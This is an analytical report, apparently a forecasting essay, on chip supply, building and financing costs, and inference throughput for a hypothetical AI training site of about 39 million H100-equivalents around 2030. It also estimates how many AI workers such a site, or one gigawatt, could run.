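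The table extends this projection to 2030 and compares it with a faster and a slower one. The faster one uses an older estimate by Epoch AI, in which the total stock grows 3.3-fold each year. The slower one assumes that spending on chips stops growing after 2026 while their value for money keeps improving at the historical 30% a year.

| Assumption | Total sold by end of 2029 | Site's share of the total | Site's share of 2029 sales | Total sold by end of 2030 | Site's share of the total |
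|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock grows 3.3 times a year | 2.4 billion | 1.6% | 2.4% | 7.8 billion | 0.5% |
| Annual sales grow 2.5 times a year | 870 million | 4.5% | 7.5% | 2.2 billion | 1.8% |
| Flat spending after 2026 | 230 million | 17% | 53% | 320 million | 12% |

The share of a single year's sales matters because a new site mostly installs new chips. Older ones are already in use elsewhere and need more power for the same computing. If spending stays flat, a site that opens at the end of 2029 would have to take more than half of that year's chip production, or accumulate chips over several years.

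The growth in the two faster projections probably cannot last until 2029. Even if IT power per H100-equivalent fell by then to the lowest figure estimated for the worked example, 870 million H100-equivalents would need about 270 gigawatts, more than a fifth of the United States' generating capacity. Packaging capacity is also unlikely to grow fast enough. If CoWoS capacity takes two years to double from its level at the end of 2026, computing per wafer would have to grow nearly 1.8 times a year to sustain overall growth of 2.5 times a year. The total for 2029 is therefore more likely to lie between the second and third rows, with one site taking 5% to 17% of all the computing ever sold.

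No site has come close to such a share. New Carlisle had about 2.5% of the world total at the end of 2025, and Colossus 2 would have about 2.8% in November 2026 if sales that year follow the projection. If the largest site's share stays at 2.8%, it will have 39 million H100-equivalents only when the world total reaches 1.4 billion. That would not happen until mid-2030, even if sales keep growing 2.5-fold each year.

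In a 2024 study, Epoch AI was more optimistic about chips. It expected 100 million H100-equivalents to be available for a single training run by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million, after allowing for competition between developers and for the chips that serve users. The worked example is well within that range. But the estimate covers chips at any number of sites, and its lower end would supply only half the chips the run needs.

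### Whether one buyer could get that share

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15%. The total was probably less than half even with the AI laboratories of Google and Meta included.

| Developer | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Where they were |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Rented from several cloud companies |
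| Anthropic | 1 million or more | About 500,000 at New Carlisle, the rest at other Amazon and Google sites |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | About 550,000 at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 |
| Google DeepMind | Probably under half of Google's 4 to 5 million | Google's own sites |
| Meta's AI laboratory | Probably fewer than OpenAI | Meta's own sites and rented ones |

These estimates cover computing used rather than owned. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, and Epoch AI finds that five companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) control about two-thirds of the world total. Google owned about a quarter at the end of 2025, although about half of that served its cloud business.

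Suppose one developer has OpenAI's share, 10% to 15%, of the world's H100-equivalents at the end of 2029. If the world has 870 million, the developer would have 87 to 130 million and would need to put 30% to 45% of them at one site to fill it. Anthropic already had about half of its computing at New Carlisle, so that concentration is realistic. But if the world has 230 million, the developer would have 23 to 34 million, too few to fill the site even if it put all of them there.

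The leading developers' share of the world's computing capacity is likely to grow. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two leading developers start with a combined 20% and grow a third faster than the rest of the industry, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% after five. Once they have most of the available chips, they can grow only as fast as production does.

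CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports a plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. At the efficiency projected for Hyperion, 20 gigawatts would power about 44 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the worked example needs. Only part of this is firm so far. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Broadcom describes a contractual commitment to deploy 1.3 gigawatts for OpenAI in 2027, out of 10 gigawatts planned by 2029.

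One developer could therefore plausibly obtain 39 million H100-equivalents by about 2030 if spending on chips keeps growing. Putting them all in one place would be harder, because the developer would have to leave much of its other work short of chips or win a far larger share of production than any developer has now.

### Dependence on Taiwan

Nearly every way of supplying such a site with chips depends on Taiwan. TSMC is developing 13 plants there, and many wafers from Arizona may still have to go there for packaging. GlobalFoundries has agreed to make interposers for TSMC in the United States, but Tom's Hardware notes that production will increase only in the first half of 2028 and that interposers are just one part of the packaging process.

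A blockade, a war or a major earthquake in Taiwan could stop most of the world's production of AI chips for months or years. The data behind past growth rates include no such event, so the confidence intervals around those rates do not cover one. A forecaster can estimate the chance of a long interruption separately and give a second forecast date for that case. China could also affect supply through export restrictions. According to Observer, TSMC is exploring equipment with fewer rare-earth components in case such restrictions disrupt deliveries.

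### China and export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips, HBM and chipmaking equipment to China. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output. At that rate, filling the site in the worked example would take 44 years. Memory is the main obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China produced that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei's chips also perform worse because their manufacturer cannot buy the most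 advanced lithography machines, and by then this will be holding Huawei back too.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts of IT power and will have 141,000 in early 2028. Its current capacity is 5.5% of Colossus 2's, down from the earlier 7% because Colossus 2 has grown. Horinger needs 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, two and a half times as much as Colossus 2, so the worked example would need 82 gigawatts with Horinger's chips.

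China could gain computing power faster by importing chips than by making them. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the United States allowed the export of 3 million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026, they would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. That would be enough for one of the world's largest sites today, but only a thirteenth of what the worked example needs. Smuggling appears to be on a smaller scale. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, enough to buy roughly 100,000 H100s. A Chinese site with 39 million H100-equivalents by the early 2030s would require the export controls to end, or Chinese production to grow much faster than anyone has shown to be possible.

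### Chips sold, chips running and the limits of peak speed

Sales figures count chips that have been delivered, and installing them takes time. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year said it took only weeks. Nvidia may also record a sale before the chips reach a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the average delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

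Counting chips as running as soon as they are sold also distorts projections, because so much of the stock is always new. If sales grow 2.5 times a year and installation takes two quarters, about 550 million H100-equivalents will be running at the end of 2029 instead of 870 million, and the site's share rises from 4.5% to 7%. Forgetting that old chips eventually stop working matters less while the stock grows this quickly.

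H100-equivalents also ignore how fast a chip can read its memory. Huawei's Ascend 950DT counts as half an H100 because it does half as much 8-bit arithmetic, even though it reads its memory about as fast. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit, so the conversion suits the training run in the worked example.

The H100-equivalent is a less suitable measure for running finished models. Epoch AI measured how much work the world's chips could do when running AI agents, accounting for memory and the links between chips. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster who used H100-equivalents to estimate how many copies of a model the world could run would have missed more than half of that year's growth.

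## What such a site costs and who can pay

Chips account for most of the cost of a site. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of IT power costs $44 billion to build, including $30 billion for chips, servers and the network that connects them. The site in the worked example needs roughly 8 to 12 gigawatts if it opens at the end of 2030, so its owner would have to raise several hundred billion dollars before training could begin.

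### What one gigawatt costs

The other $14 billion in Epoch AI's estimate pays for the building, its cooling and electrical equipment, construction labour and land. In *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) assume that one of Nvidia's Rubin chips costs $80,500 with its share of the server and uses 3,000 watts, so a gigawatt runs about 333,000 chips. They add $15 billion per gigawatt for the data centre and $2.5 billion per gigawatt for new power supply. Foxconn, which builds AI servers, expects a site with the same generation of chips to hold 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

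| Source | IT hardware | Buildings, cooling and power supply | Total per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $30 billion | $14 billion | $44 billion |
| Lee and Greenbaum | $27 billion | $18 billion | $45 billion |
| Foxconn, in Wccftech | $32 billion | $15 billion | $47 billion |

The totals are closer than the assumptions behind them. At 72 chips per rack, Foxconn's price is $126,000 per chip, over 50% more than Lee and Greenbaum's, but Foxconn assumes a gigawatt can power only 256,000 chips. Foxconn may be counting facility power, or including more of the network in the price of a rack. Morgan Stanley puts the price of a rack at about $8 million, which would lower Foxconn's total to $43 billion.

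The brokerage Bernstein estimated the cost at only $35 billion per gigawatt in 2025, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Mechanical and electrical systems make up nearly a third of that. Generators and turbines account for about 6% of the total, transformers 5%, backup power units 4% and cooling 4%. Bernstein priced an older generation of chips and may also have measured facility power rather than IT power. At a PUE of 1.3, Epoch AI's $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power equals $34 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

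At the other end of the range, Jensen Huang says a gigawatt can cost up to $50 billion, The Information reports. Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the most expensive part.

Loans for new sites provide an independent check on modeled costs. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), lenders have committed $34.5 billion for just over a gigawatt of Google chips that Anthropic will use. They have also lent $15.2 billion for buildings with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Loans for chips and buildings together come to about $45 billion per gigawatt, not counting the developers' own money.

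The hardware figures rarely separate networking from chips. If networking makes up 15% of the total, as it does of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, it accounts for about $4.5 billion of Epoch AI's $30 billion figure.

Lee and Greenbaum estimate that the building for a traditional cloud data centre costs about $10 million per megawatt, and that those for the next AI sites will cost $15 million to $20 million per megawatt because denser racks need more elaborate cooling and power supply.

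### The price of the worked example

A site of 8 to 12 gigawatts costs $350 billion to $530 billion at $44 billion per gigawatt. Estimates of the cost per gigawatt range from $35 billion to $50 billion, so the total could be anywhere from $280 billion to $600 billion.

A forecaster can also start from the price of computing. Colossus 2 cost about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, so 39 million would cost $1.25 trillion today. About $860 billion of that would be for hardware, if its share is the same as in Epoch AI's estimate. Chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing per dollar each year. If that continues, the hardware would cost $260 billion by the end of 2030. Buildings for 8 to 12 gigawatts would add $110 billion to $170 billion, for a total of $375 billion to $430 billion. If the site opened a year earlier, it would need 12 to 16 gigawatts and cost $510 billion to $565 billion.

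Combining these two methods is a mistake because it counts most of the progress in chips twice. The estimate of 8 to 12 gigawatts already assumes that future chips do more computing per watt. A forecaster who multiplies those gigawatts by today's cost per gigawatt, then divides by the gain in value for money over four and a half years, makes this mistake and gets $110 billion to $160 billion.

Pilz and colleagues put the cost of the 9-gigawatt system they projected for June 2030 at $200 billion. This covers only the hardware, although ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* presents it as the price of building a data centre. Buildings and power supply would add $100 billion to $125 billion at Epoch AI's rate. The projected system also has only about half the computing capacity of the worked example. With these adjustments, the projection is consistent with the estimates here, and $200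 billion is too low for a site of this size.

### Running costs and the life of a chip

Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs its owner $8.5 billion a year. About $600 million of this is electricity, assuming a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a PUE of 1.14 and an average load of 71%. Foxconn expects electricity to cost $1.3 billion a year, which would fit a site that runs at full load and pays about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour.

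Most of the yearly cost is capital, which includes depreciation (the purchase price spread over the years the asset stays useful) and the return investors expect. In Epoch AI's model, these add up to 24% of the purchase price per year for servers and 13% for buildings. The rate is higher for servers because they wear out or become obsolete much sooner.

Companies and analysts disagree about how long the hardware will last. Epoch AI calculates that the site would cost $13 billion a year if the hardware lasted three years, and $7 billion if it lasted seven. Companies usually assume four to six years. Lee and Greenbaum report that many analysts think this is too long, because Nvidia brings out a much better chip every year. An owner who spreads the cost of a $50,000 chip over five years records $10,000 a year, and has to keep doing so even if the chip stops being worth running after three.

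However, rental prices for Nvidia's A100 and H100, released in 2020 and 2022, are still high enough to suggest useful lives of five to six years or more. Older chips can do work that doesn't need the fastest hardware, such as generating synthetic data or serving smaller models. Lee and Greenbaum point out that these prices could also reflect the current shortage of computing power.

The shortage probably matters a great deal. If value for money improves by 30% a year, a buyer can match a four-year-old chip's computing power for about 35% of its original price. The owner can earn more from the old chip than that lower price implies only while new chips are hard to get. Scarce power has the opposite effect, because an old chip takes up power capacity that a new one could use to do several times as much computing. A forecaster who assumes a seven-year chip life at a site with limited power should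 therefore explain why the owner would keep the old chips in place.

### The site, the run and the company

Forecasters often write of "the cost of AGI" without saying which of these costs they mean:

| Cost in the worked example | Amount | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Building the site | $350 billion to $530 billion | 8 to 12 gigawatts at $44 billion each |
| One 100-day training run | $19 billion to $28 billion | 100 days of the site's yearly cost, at $8.5 billion per gigawatt |
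| All the developer's computing for a year | $150 billion to $340 billion | The site's yearly cost, if the site holds 30% to 45% of the developer's computing |

Charging the whole site to one training run overstates the run's cost by a factor of about 19, because the chips can do other work before and after it. But a developer with $25 billion might still be unable to do the run, because someone has to build the site first, and will do so only if they expect to use or sell its computing for years. The run would cost $15 billion to $23 billion if the chips last seven years, and $28 billion to $43 billion if they last three.

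A developer's total spending is larger still because it includes failed runs, experiments and serving customers. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. Dividing this total by the number of models released would not give the cost of training one model.

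Renting avoids the construction bill but can be expensive. InterCapital reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Owning both sites would cost about $13 billion a year at Epoch AI's rate, and Anthropic shares them with other users. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so the price probably includes a premium for flexibility. The Tribune reports that Anthropic secured $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter, which it described as significantly more expensive than capacity under multi-year contracts.

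### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of a given AI capability is falling much faster than the price of chips. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues compared the cost of running models on benchmarks (standard tests of ability). The price of reaching a fixed score in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms.

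The most advanced models have become more expensive to train. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of hardware and energy for the most expensive training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Costs rose because developers increased the size of their runs faster than chips became cheaper. Testing the best models can also become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the recent progress on benchmarks came from models that cost more to run.

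The falling price applies to what earlier models could already do, not to the first AGI. If the cost of a $400 billion site fell by a factor of five every year, it would be about $640 million after four years, less than 2% of what a single gigawatt costs now.

When the price per token falls, the cost of a finished task doesn't fall as much, because newer models use more tokens. Epoch AI found in 2025 that reasoning models' answers to benchmark questions were getting five times longer each year, and other models' answers 2.2 times longer. If the price per token falls tenfold while a task takes five times as many tokens, the task costs half as much as before. Failed attempts add to the cost. A system that succeeds half the time at $1 per attempt costs $2 per completed task, plus the cost of finding the failures.

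Lower prices also need not reduce a developer's revenue if use grows fast enough. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an informal estimate that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them grows three- to fourfold. Customers competing for scarce computing help pay for new sites. Forecasts that assume prices will keep falling should therefore include growth in use as well.

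### Who spends this much now

A site costing about $400 billion would take all of Amazon's capital spending (money for buildings and equipment) for nearly two years at the 2026 rate. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* puts 2026 capital spending at about $220 billion for Amazon, $200 billion for Alphabet, $175 billion for Microsoft and $150 billion for Meta. The four spent $207 billion in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which draws on the Financial Times.

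Analysts have repeatedly underestimated this growth. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* reports that analysts have raised their forecasts for 2027 by an average of 183% across the four companies and Oracle, when the usual revision is 33%. They now expect more than $1 trillion.

Epoch AI found that capital spending at the same five companies grew about 70% a year between 2023 and early 2026, while their cash from operations grew 23%. It projected that spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) puts that point in the second quarter. Finance.ua reports that by the third quarter, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together had spent $45 billion more than their operations brought in, whereas a year earlier they had $36 billion left over. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left.

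All these companies remain profitable, partly because their accounts spread the cost of a chip over several years, even though they must pay the supplier at once. Paying for a new site of this size would still require borrowing, issuing new shares or much higher revenue.

SpaceX's plans show how large the gap between cost and funding can be. Finance.ua reports that the company plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, compared with $88 billion of investment across the whole company in 2026. At $44 billion per gigawatt, $278 billion would pay for about 6 gigawatts, but SpaceX is aiming for 13, which would cost about $570 billion. Its share sale in June raised $75 billion.

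### The revenue it would take

Running a site of 8 to 12 gigawatts costs $68 billion to $102 billion a year at Epoch AI's rate. Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on computing and infrastructure. A developer with the same ratio would need annual revenue of $117 billion to $176 billion to support this site alone. If the site held 30% to 45% of the developer's computing, the developer would need $260 billion to $590 billion.

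Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, so it would have to grow 4 to 9 times. That seems possible by 2030 for a company whose revenue rose more than twelvefold in the past year. But growth slowed in the third quarter, when revenue rose 47% from $11.56 billion in the second, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company also returned to an operating loss.

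Anthropic has agreed to buy and lease $895 billion of computing, and it expects to incur about $448 billion of that before December 2030. This averages more than $100 billion a year, enough to cover the yearly cost of about 12 gigawatts. But the agreements are spread across many suppliers and sites, and do not give Anthropic a single campus of that size.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic also had $131 billion in cash in October. It raised another $107 billion in November by selling shares, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The total is more than half the price of the site, but Anthropic's existing commitments will use up much of it.

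### Borrowing the rest

Anthropic's earlier financing suggests that a developer doesn't need to have the money itself. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt funding the programme, and lenders arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026.

The lenders fund a company set up only to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money from the chips. Broadcom, which supplies the chips and profits from the sale, has promised to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of the loans. Most of that debt pays 5.75% interest. Another $4.5 billion has no such guarantee and pays 8.5%, so some investors will risk lending directly against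 Anthropic's future income. Google similarly guarantees part of the rent on the buildings.

Broadcom's plan for more than 20 gigawatts would extend this arrangement, with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone as partners. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor quoted by Mint, also thinks the worries are overblown, because the growth of Anthropic and OpenAI shows that customers will pay for AI.

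The same guarantees could make a downturn worse. If demand for AI falls, Anthropic will find it harder to pay, the chips will lose resale value, and Broadcom and Google will earn less just as lenders ask them to cover the losses. The guarantees protect lenders well if one developer gets into trouble, but much less if the whole industry does. Other borrowers are adopting similar arrangements. Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua.

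Some lenders and shareholders are already uneasy. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* reports that the credit-rating agency Moody's warned in July 2026 that spending plans could threaten the credit quality of six large companies with about $460 billion of direct debt. S&P, another rating agency, had just cut Oracle's rating to one notch above junk, the level at which many funds may no longer buy a company's bonds. The largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after the third-quarter results. UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* reports that Oracle expects its capital spending to fall in its 2029 financial year.

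Anthropic's share sale supports both views. Investors paid more than the company had originally asked, and the shares rose 17% on the first day. The Nasdaq index fell 2.3% that day, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* describes investors who doubt that the industry's spending will pay off soon.

Even without a crash, spending cannot keep growing by 70% a year until 2030. Epoch AI estimates that investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share. If it grew by 70% a year, it would reach around 10% of GDP by early 2030.

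Past loans are good evidence that developers can finance sites of one or two gigawatts, but weaker evidence for a $400 billion site, which would need more than ten times as much as the largest of these deals. On $400 billion, the difference between 5.75% and 8.5% interest is $11 billion a year. A company could probably raise the money by 2030 if AI revenue keeps at least doubling each year. But power takes so long to secure that the company would have to make its first large commitments years earlier, before lenders could know whether the revenue would come.

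## How many AI workers one site could run

A simple division estimates how many copies of a finished model a developer could run on the chips that trained it:

Number of workers = computing available ÷ computing per worker

In the worked example, the site sustains 2.3e22 FLOP/s during a 100-day training run and could afterwards use the same computing power to run copies of the model. The computing power needed per AI worker is much harder to estimate, because it depends on the size of the model, how efficiently the chips run it and how much output it takes to replace one person.

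### Early estimates

Holden Karnofsky estimated in 2022 that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. This is a total amount of work, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If the training computation equals 300 million copy-years and the run took 100 days, the hardware could run about 1.1 billion copies at once.

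Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, based his estimate on OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. He assumed that training it took 3e25 FLOP over 115 days, or 3e18 FLOP/s. He inferred from the usual ratio of training data to model size that it had 500 billion parameters. A model needs about 2 FLOP per parameter to produce a token, so GPT-4 would need 1e12 FLOP per token, and the hardware that trained it could produce 3 million tokens a second. Davidson allowed each copy 10 tokens a second, a deliberately high estimate of how fast one person writes, speaks and thinks in words, so the hardware could run 300,000 copies at once.

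He then assumed that each new generation would have ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training data. Training would take 100 times as much computation, but generating each token would take only ten times as much, so the training hardware for each generation could run ten times as many copies as the last. The hardware that trained GPT-5 could run 3 million copies of it, and the hardware for GPT-6 could run 30 million.

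Aschenbrenner instead assumes that the cost per token stays flat, as it roughly did between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and estimates perhaps 100 million human equivalents. He also requires only 100 tokens a minute from each worker, about a sixth of Davidson's rate. Amodei gives no cost per copy for his "millions of instances".

### Five results for the same site

The next table applies different assumptions about the compute needed to run an AI worker to the site in the worked example. Where a method is based on token counts, each worker produces 10 tokens a second.

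| Assumption about running costs | Workers |
|---|---|
| Cost per token rises in proportion to training computation, at GPT-3's ratio | 10,000 |
| Cost per token rises with the square root of training computation, as in Davidson's extrapolation | 28 million |
| Cost per token stays at Davidson's figure for GPT-4 | 2.3 billion |
| Each worker needs 1e15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain | 23 million |
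| Each H100-equivalent produces 2.6 tokens a second | 10 million |

Training GPT-3 took about 900 billion times as much computation as producing one token with it. At this ratio, a developer could run about 10,000 copies of a model on the hardware that trained it, however large the training run. But there is little reason to expect the ratio to be fixed, because training computation depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of data, while the computation per token depends mainly on the parameters.

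The last row starts from the writer Benjamin Todd's estimate that one H100 can produce 256 tokens a second with GPT-4, and assumes the AGI has 100 times as many parameters. It is the only row that allows for the time chips spend waiting for memory. If future chips wait less, as Todd expects, the result could rise to about 33 million.

Three of the five results lie between 10 million and 28 million, but they only weakly confirm each other because they share several inputs. The mean of all five, about 470 million, is a worse guide because nearly all of it comes from the row with flat costs.

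Every row also assumes that the AI gets as much done per token as a person would. If it gets less done, the number of workers falls in proportion. If the AI makes mistakes and has to correct them, and so needs 1,000 tokens for each one a person would need, 23 million workers become 23,000.

### How chips produce tokens

Most of these estimates count only the time chips spend on arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) instead models how the chips actually operate. It assumes that Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks run Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion parameters, about 32 billion of which are active for any one token.

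A model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel and store intermediate results in the key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them later. Arithmetic speed limits this stage. During decoding, the model produces its output one token at a time. For each token, the chips must read the model's weights (the values of its parameters) and the cache from high-bandwidth memory. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chips can read this data, therefore usually limits decoding, and the chips' arithmetic units are idle much of the time.

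At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi's weights take up 500 gigabytes. A rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading the weights once takes about 0.9 milliseconds. This takes the same time whether it produces a token for one user or for hundreds, so operators process many requests together in a batch. For requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the idealised model gives about 109,000 output tokens a second for a batch of 100, and 667,000 for a batch of 870. Beyond that size, arithmetic speed becomes the limit, and a larger batch only makes each user wait longer.

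Operators also use the idle arithmetic units. With chunked prefill, the chips start processing the input of the next requests while they generate output for the current ones. With speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

Real racks fall short of the idealised model. Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design, and found that chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. With these losses and a small delay for each token, a GB200 rack produces about 400,000 output tokens a second.

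Longer requests reduce this sharply. The cache grows with the context, which is all the text the model has to take into account, and the arithmetic for relating tokens to each other grows with the square of its length. Epoch AI estimated how much all the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 could produce at three lengths:

| Input and output per request | Output of all 48,000 racks, tokens a second | Approximate output per rack |
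|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 tokens | 20 billion | 400,000 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 tokens | 6 billion | 120,000 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 tokens | 500 million | 10,000 |

The longest requests cut output by a factor of 40 on the same chips and with the same model. A forecast that divides FLOP/s by FLOP per token would miss most of this difference.

The lowest figure is probably too pessimistic for AI agents. Epoch AI treats each request as new, but an agent makes a series of requests that each add a little to the same history. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* describes 393 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a median of 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens per request. In a typical session of 20 requests, the cache supplies 92.6% of the input. The last request reuses 234,900 tokens and adds 1,600 new ones. The sample favours long contexts because it excludes sessions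 with fewer than 20 requests.

Caching saves arithmetic but takes up memory. For a model like Kimi, 142,000 tokens of cache take about 5 gigabytes. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, enough for the model's weights and about 2,600 sessions with caches of that size. To run more sessions, an operator has to move some caches to ordinary memory or solid-state drives, and SemiAnalysis stresses that doing this efficiently is a large part of serving agents.

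The penalty for long contexts also varies between models, so a penalty measured on Kimi may not apply to the first AGI. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the delay before the first output token grows with the square of the context length for two GPT-5.6 models, but almost in proportion to it for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

Measurements on real hardware roughly agree with the model for medium-length requests. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, a hardware benchmark, replays coding sessions with an average of about 27,000 input tokens per request and a median output of about 150. In Nvidia's published results, each GB300 chip running DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open model, served 57.5 agents at once, with at least three quarters of responses running at 30 tokens a second or more. If every agent produced 30 tokens a second continuously, a rack would produce 124,000 tokens a second, close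 to Epoch AI's 120,000.

But agents pause while they use tools, and Nvidia tuned its own configuration for the test. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) also gives the speed target as 20 tokens a second, which would make the figure 83,000 per rack. The match is close enough to trust the order of magnitude.

### Workers per gigawatt

At Colossus 2, 110,000 GB200 chips used about 239 megawatts of IT power. At that rate, a gigawatt of IT power would run about 460,000 chips, or 6,400 racks. Together they could produce 2.6 billion tokens a second on short requests and 64 million on the longest.

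At 57.5 agents per chip, the same site's 460,000 chips would serve about 26 million agents. Applying Nvidia's benchmark result of 61,400 agents per megawatt to the site's IT power would give 61 million, more than twice as many, because Artificial Analysis counts only the power that the chips and their memory draw. It leaves out the other processors, the network and the cooling.

Counting workers by speed means dividing the site's output by 10 tokens a second. The alternative is to count the tokens that AI agents use to do a day's work. One firm spent about $7 to $30 on analyst work, such as building financial models and charts, that would take a person eight hours. At around $1 per million tokens, this suggests 7 million to 30 million tokens per workday, but the range is rough because it comes from a single firm.

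Nearly all of those tokens are input that the model reads again at each step. In the Claude Code sessions, the median request had about 320 input tokens for every output token. At that ratio, 30 million tokens include fewer than 100,000 output tokens. A worker who produced 10 tokens a second for eight hours would write 288,000 tokens.

| Request length | Workers at 10 output tokens a second | Workers at 30 million tokens a workday | Workers at 7 million tokens a workday |
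|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 256 million | 66 million | 280 million |
| 25,000 in, 1,000 out | 77 million | 58 million | 250 million |
| 128,000 in, 1,000 out | 6.4 million | 24 million | 100 million |

These results are for one gigawatt and a model like Kimi. The speed column falls by a factor of 40 from top to bottom. The workday columns fall by less than a factor of three because they include input tokens as well as output tokens, and long requests contain much more input.

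The columns also use different units. A worker in the speed column runs around the clock, while one in the other columns does eight hours' work a day. The 6.4 million round-the-clock workers equal 19 million eight-hour workers, close to the 24 million in the next column. If a forecast already counts eight-hour workers, multiplying by three because AI does not sleep counts the extra hours twice.

Agent work mostly falls between the last two rows, so a gigawatt could run between 6 million and 250 million AI workers. About 135 million people worked full time in the United States in 2024. But these AI workers would be copies of Kimi K2.6, which is not AGI. It scores 152 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, about the same as GPT-5 in August 2025, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026.

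The range for tokens per workday may also be too low for AGI, because companies first give agents the jobs that are easiest to split up and check. Harder work could need longer contexts and more failed attempts, and therefore more tokens per accepted result. At 300 million tokens a workday, the figure in the last row would fall to 2.4 million workers.

### A larger model and a larger site

The first AGI will probably cost more to run than Kimi. OpenAI charged 7.5 times Kimi's price per output token for GPT-5.5, its April 2026 model. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit margin and that Kimi sells close to cost, so GPT-5.5 may cost about four times as much to run as Kimi. Ten times Kimi's running cost is therefore a modest assumption for AGI.

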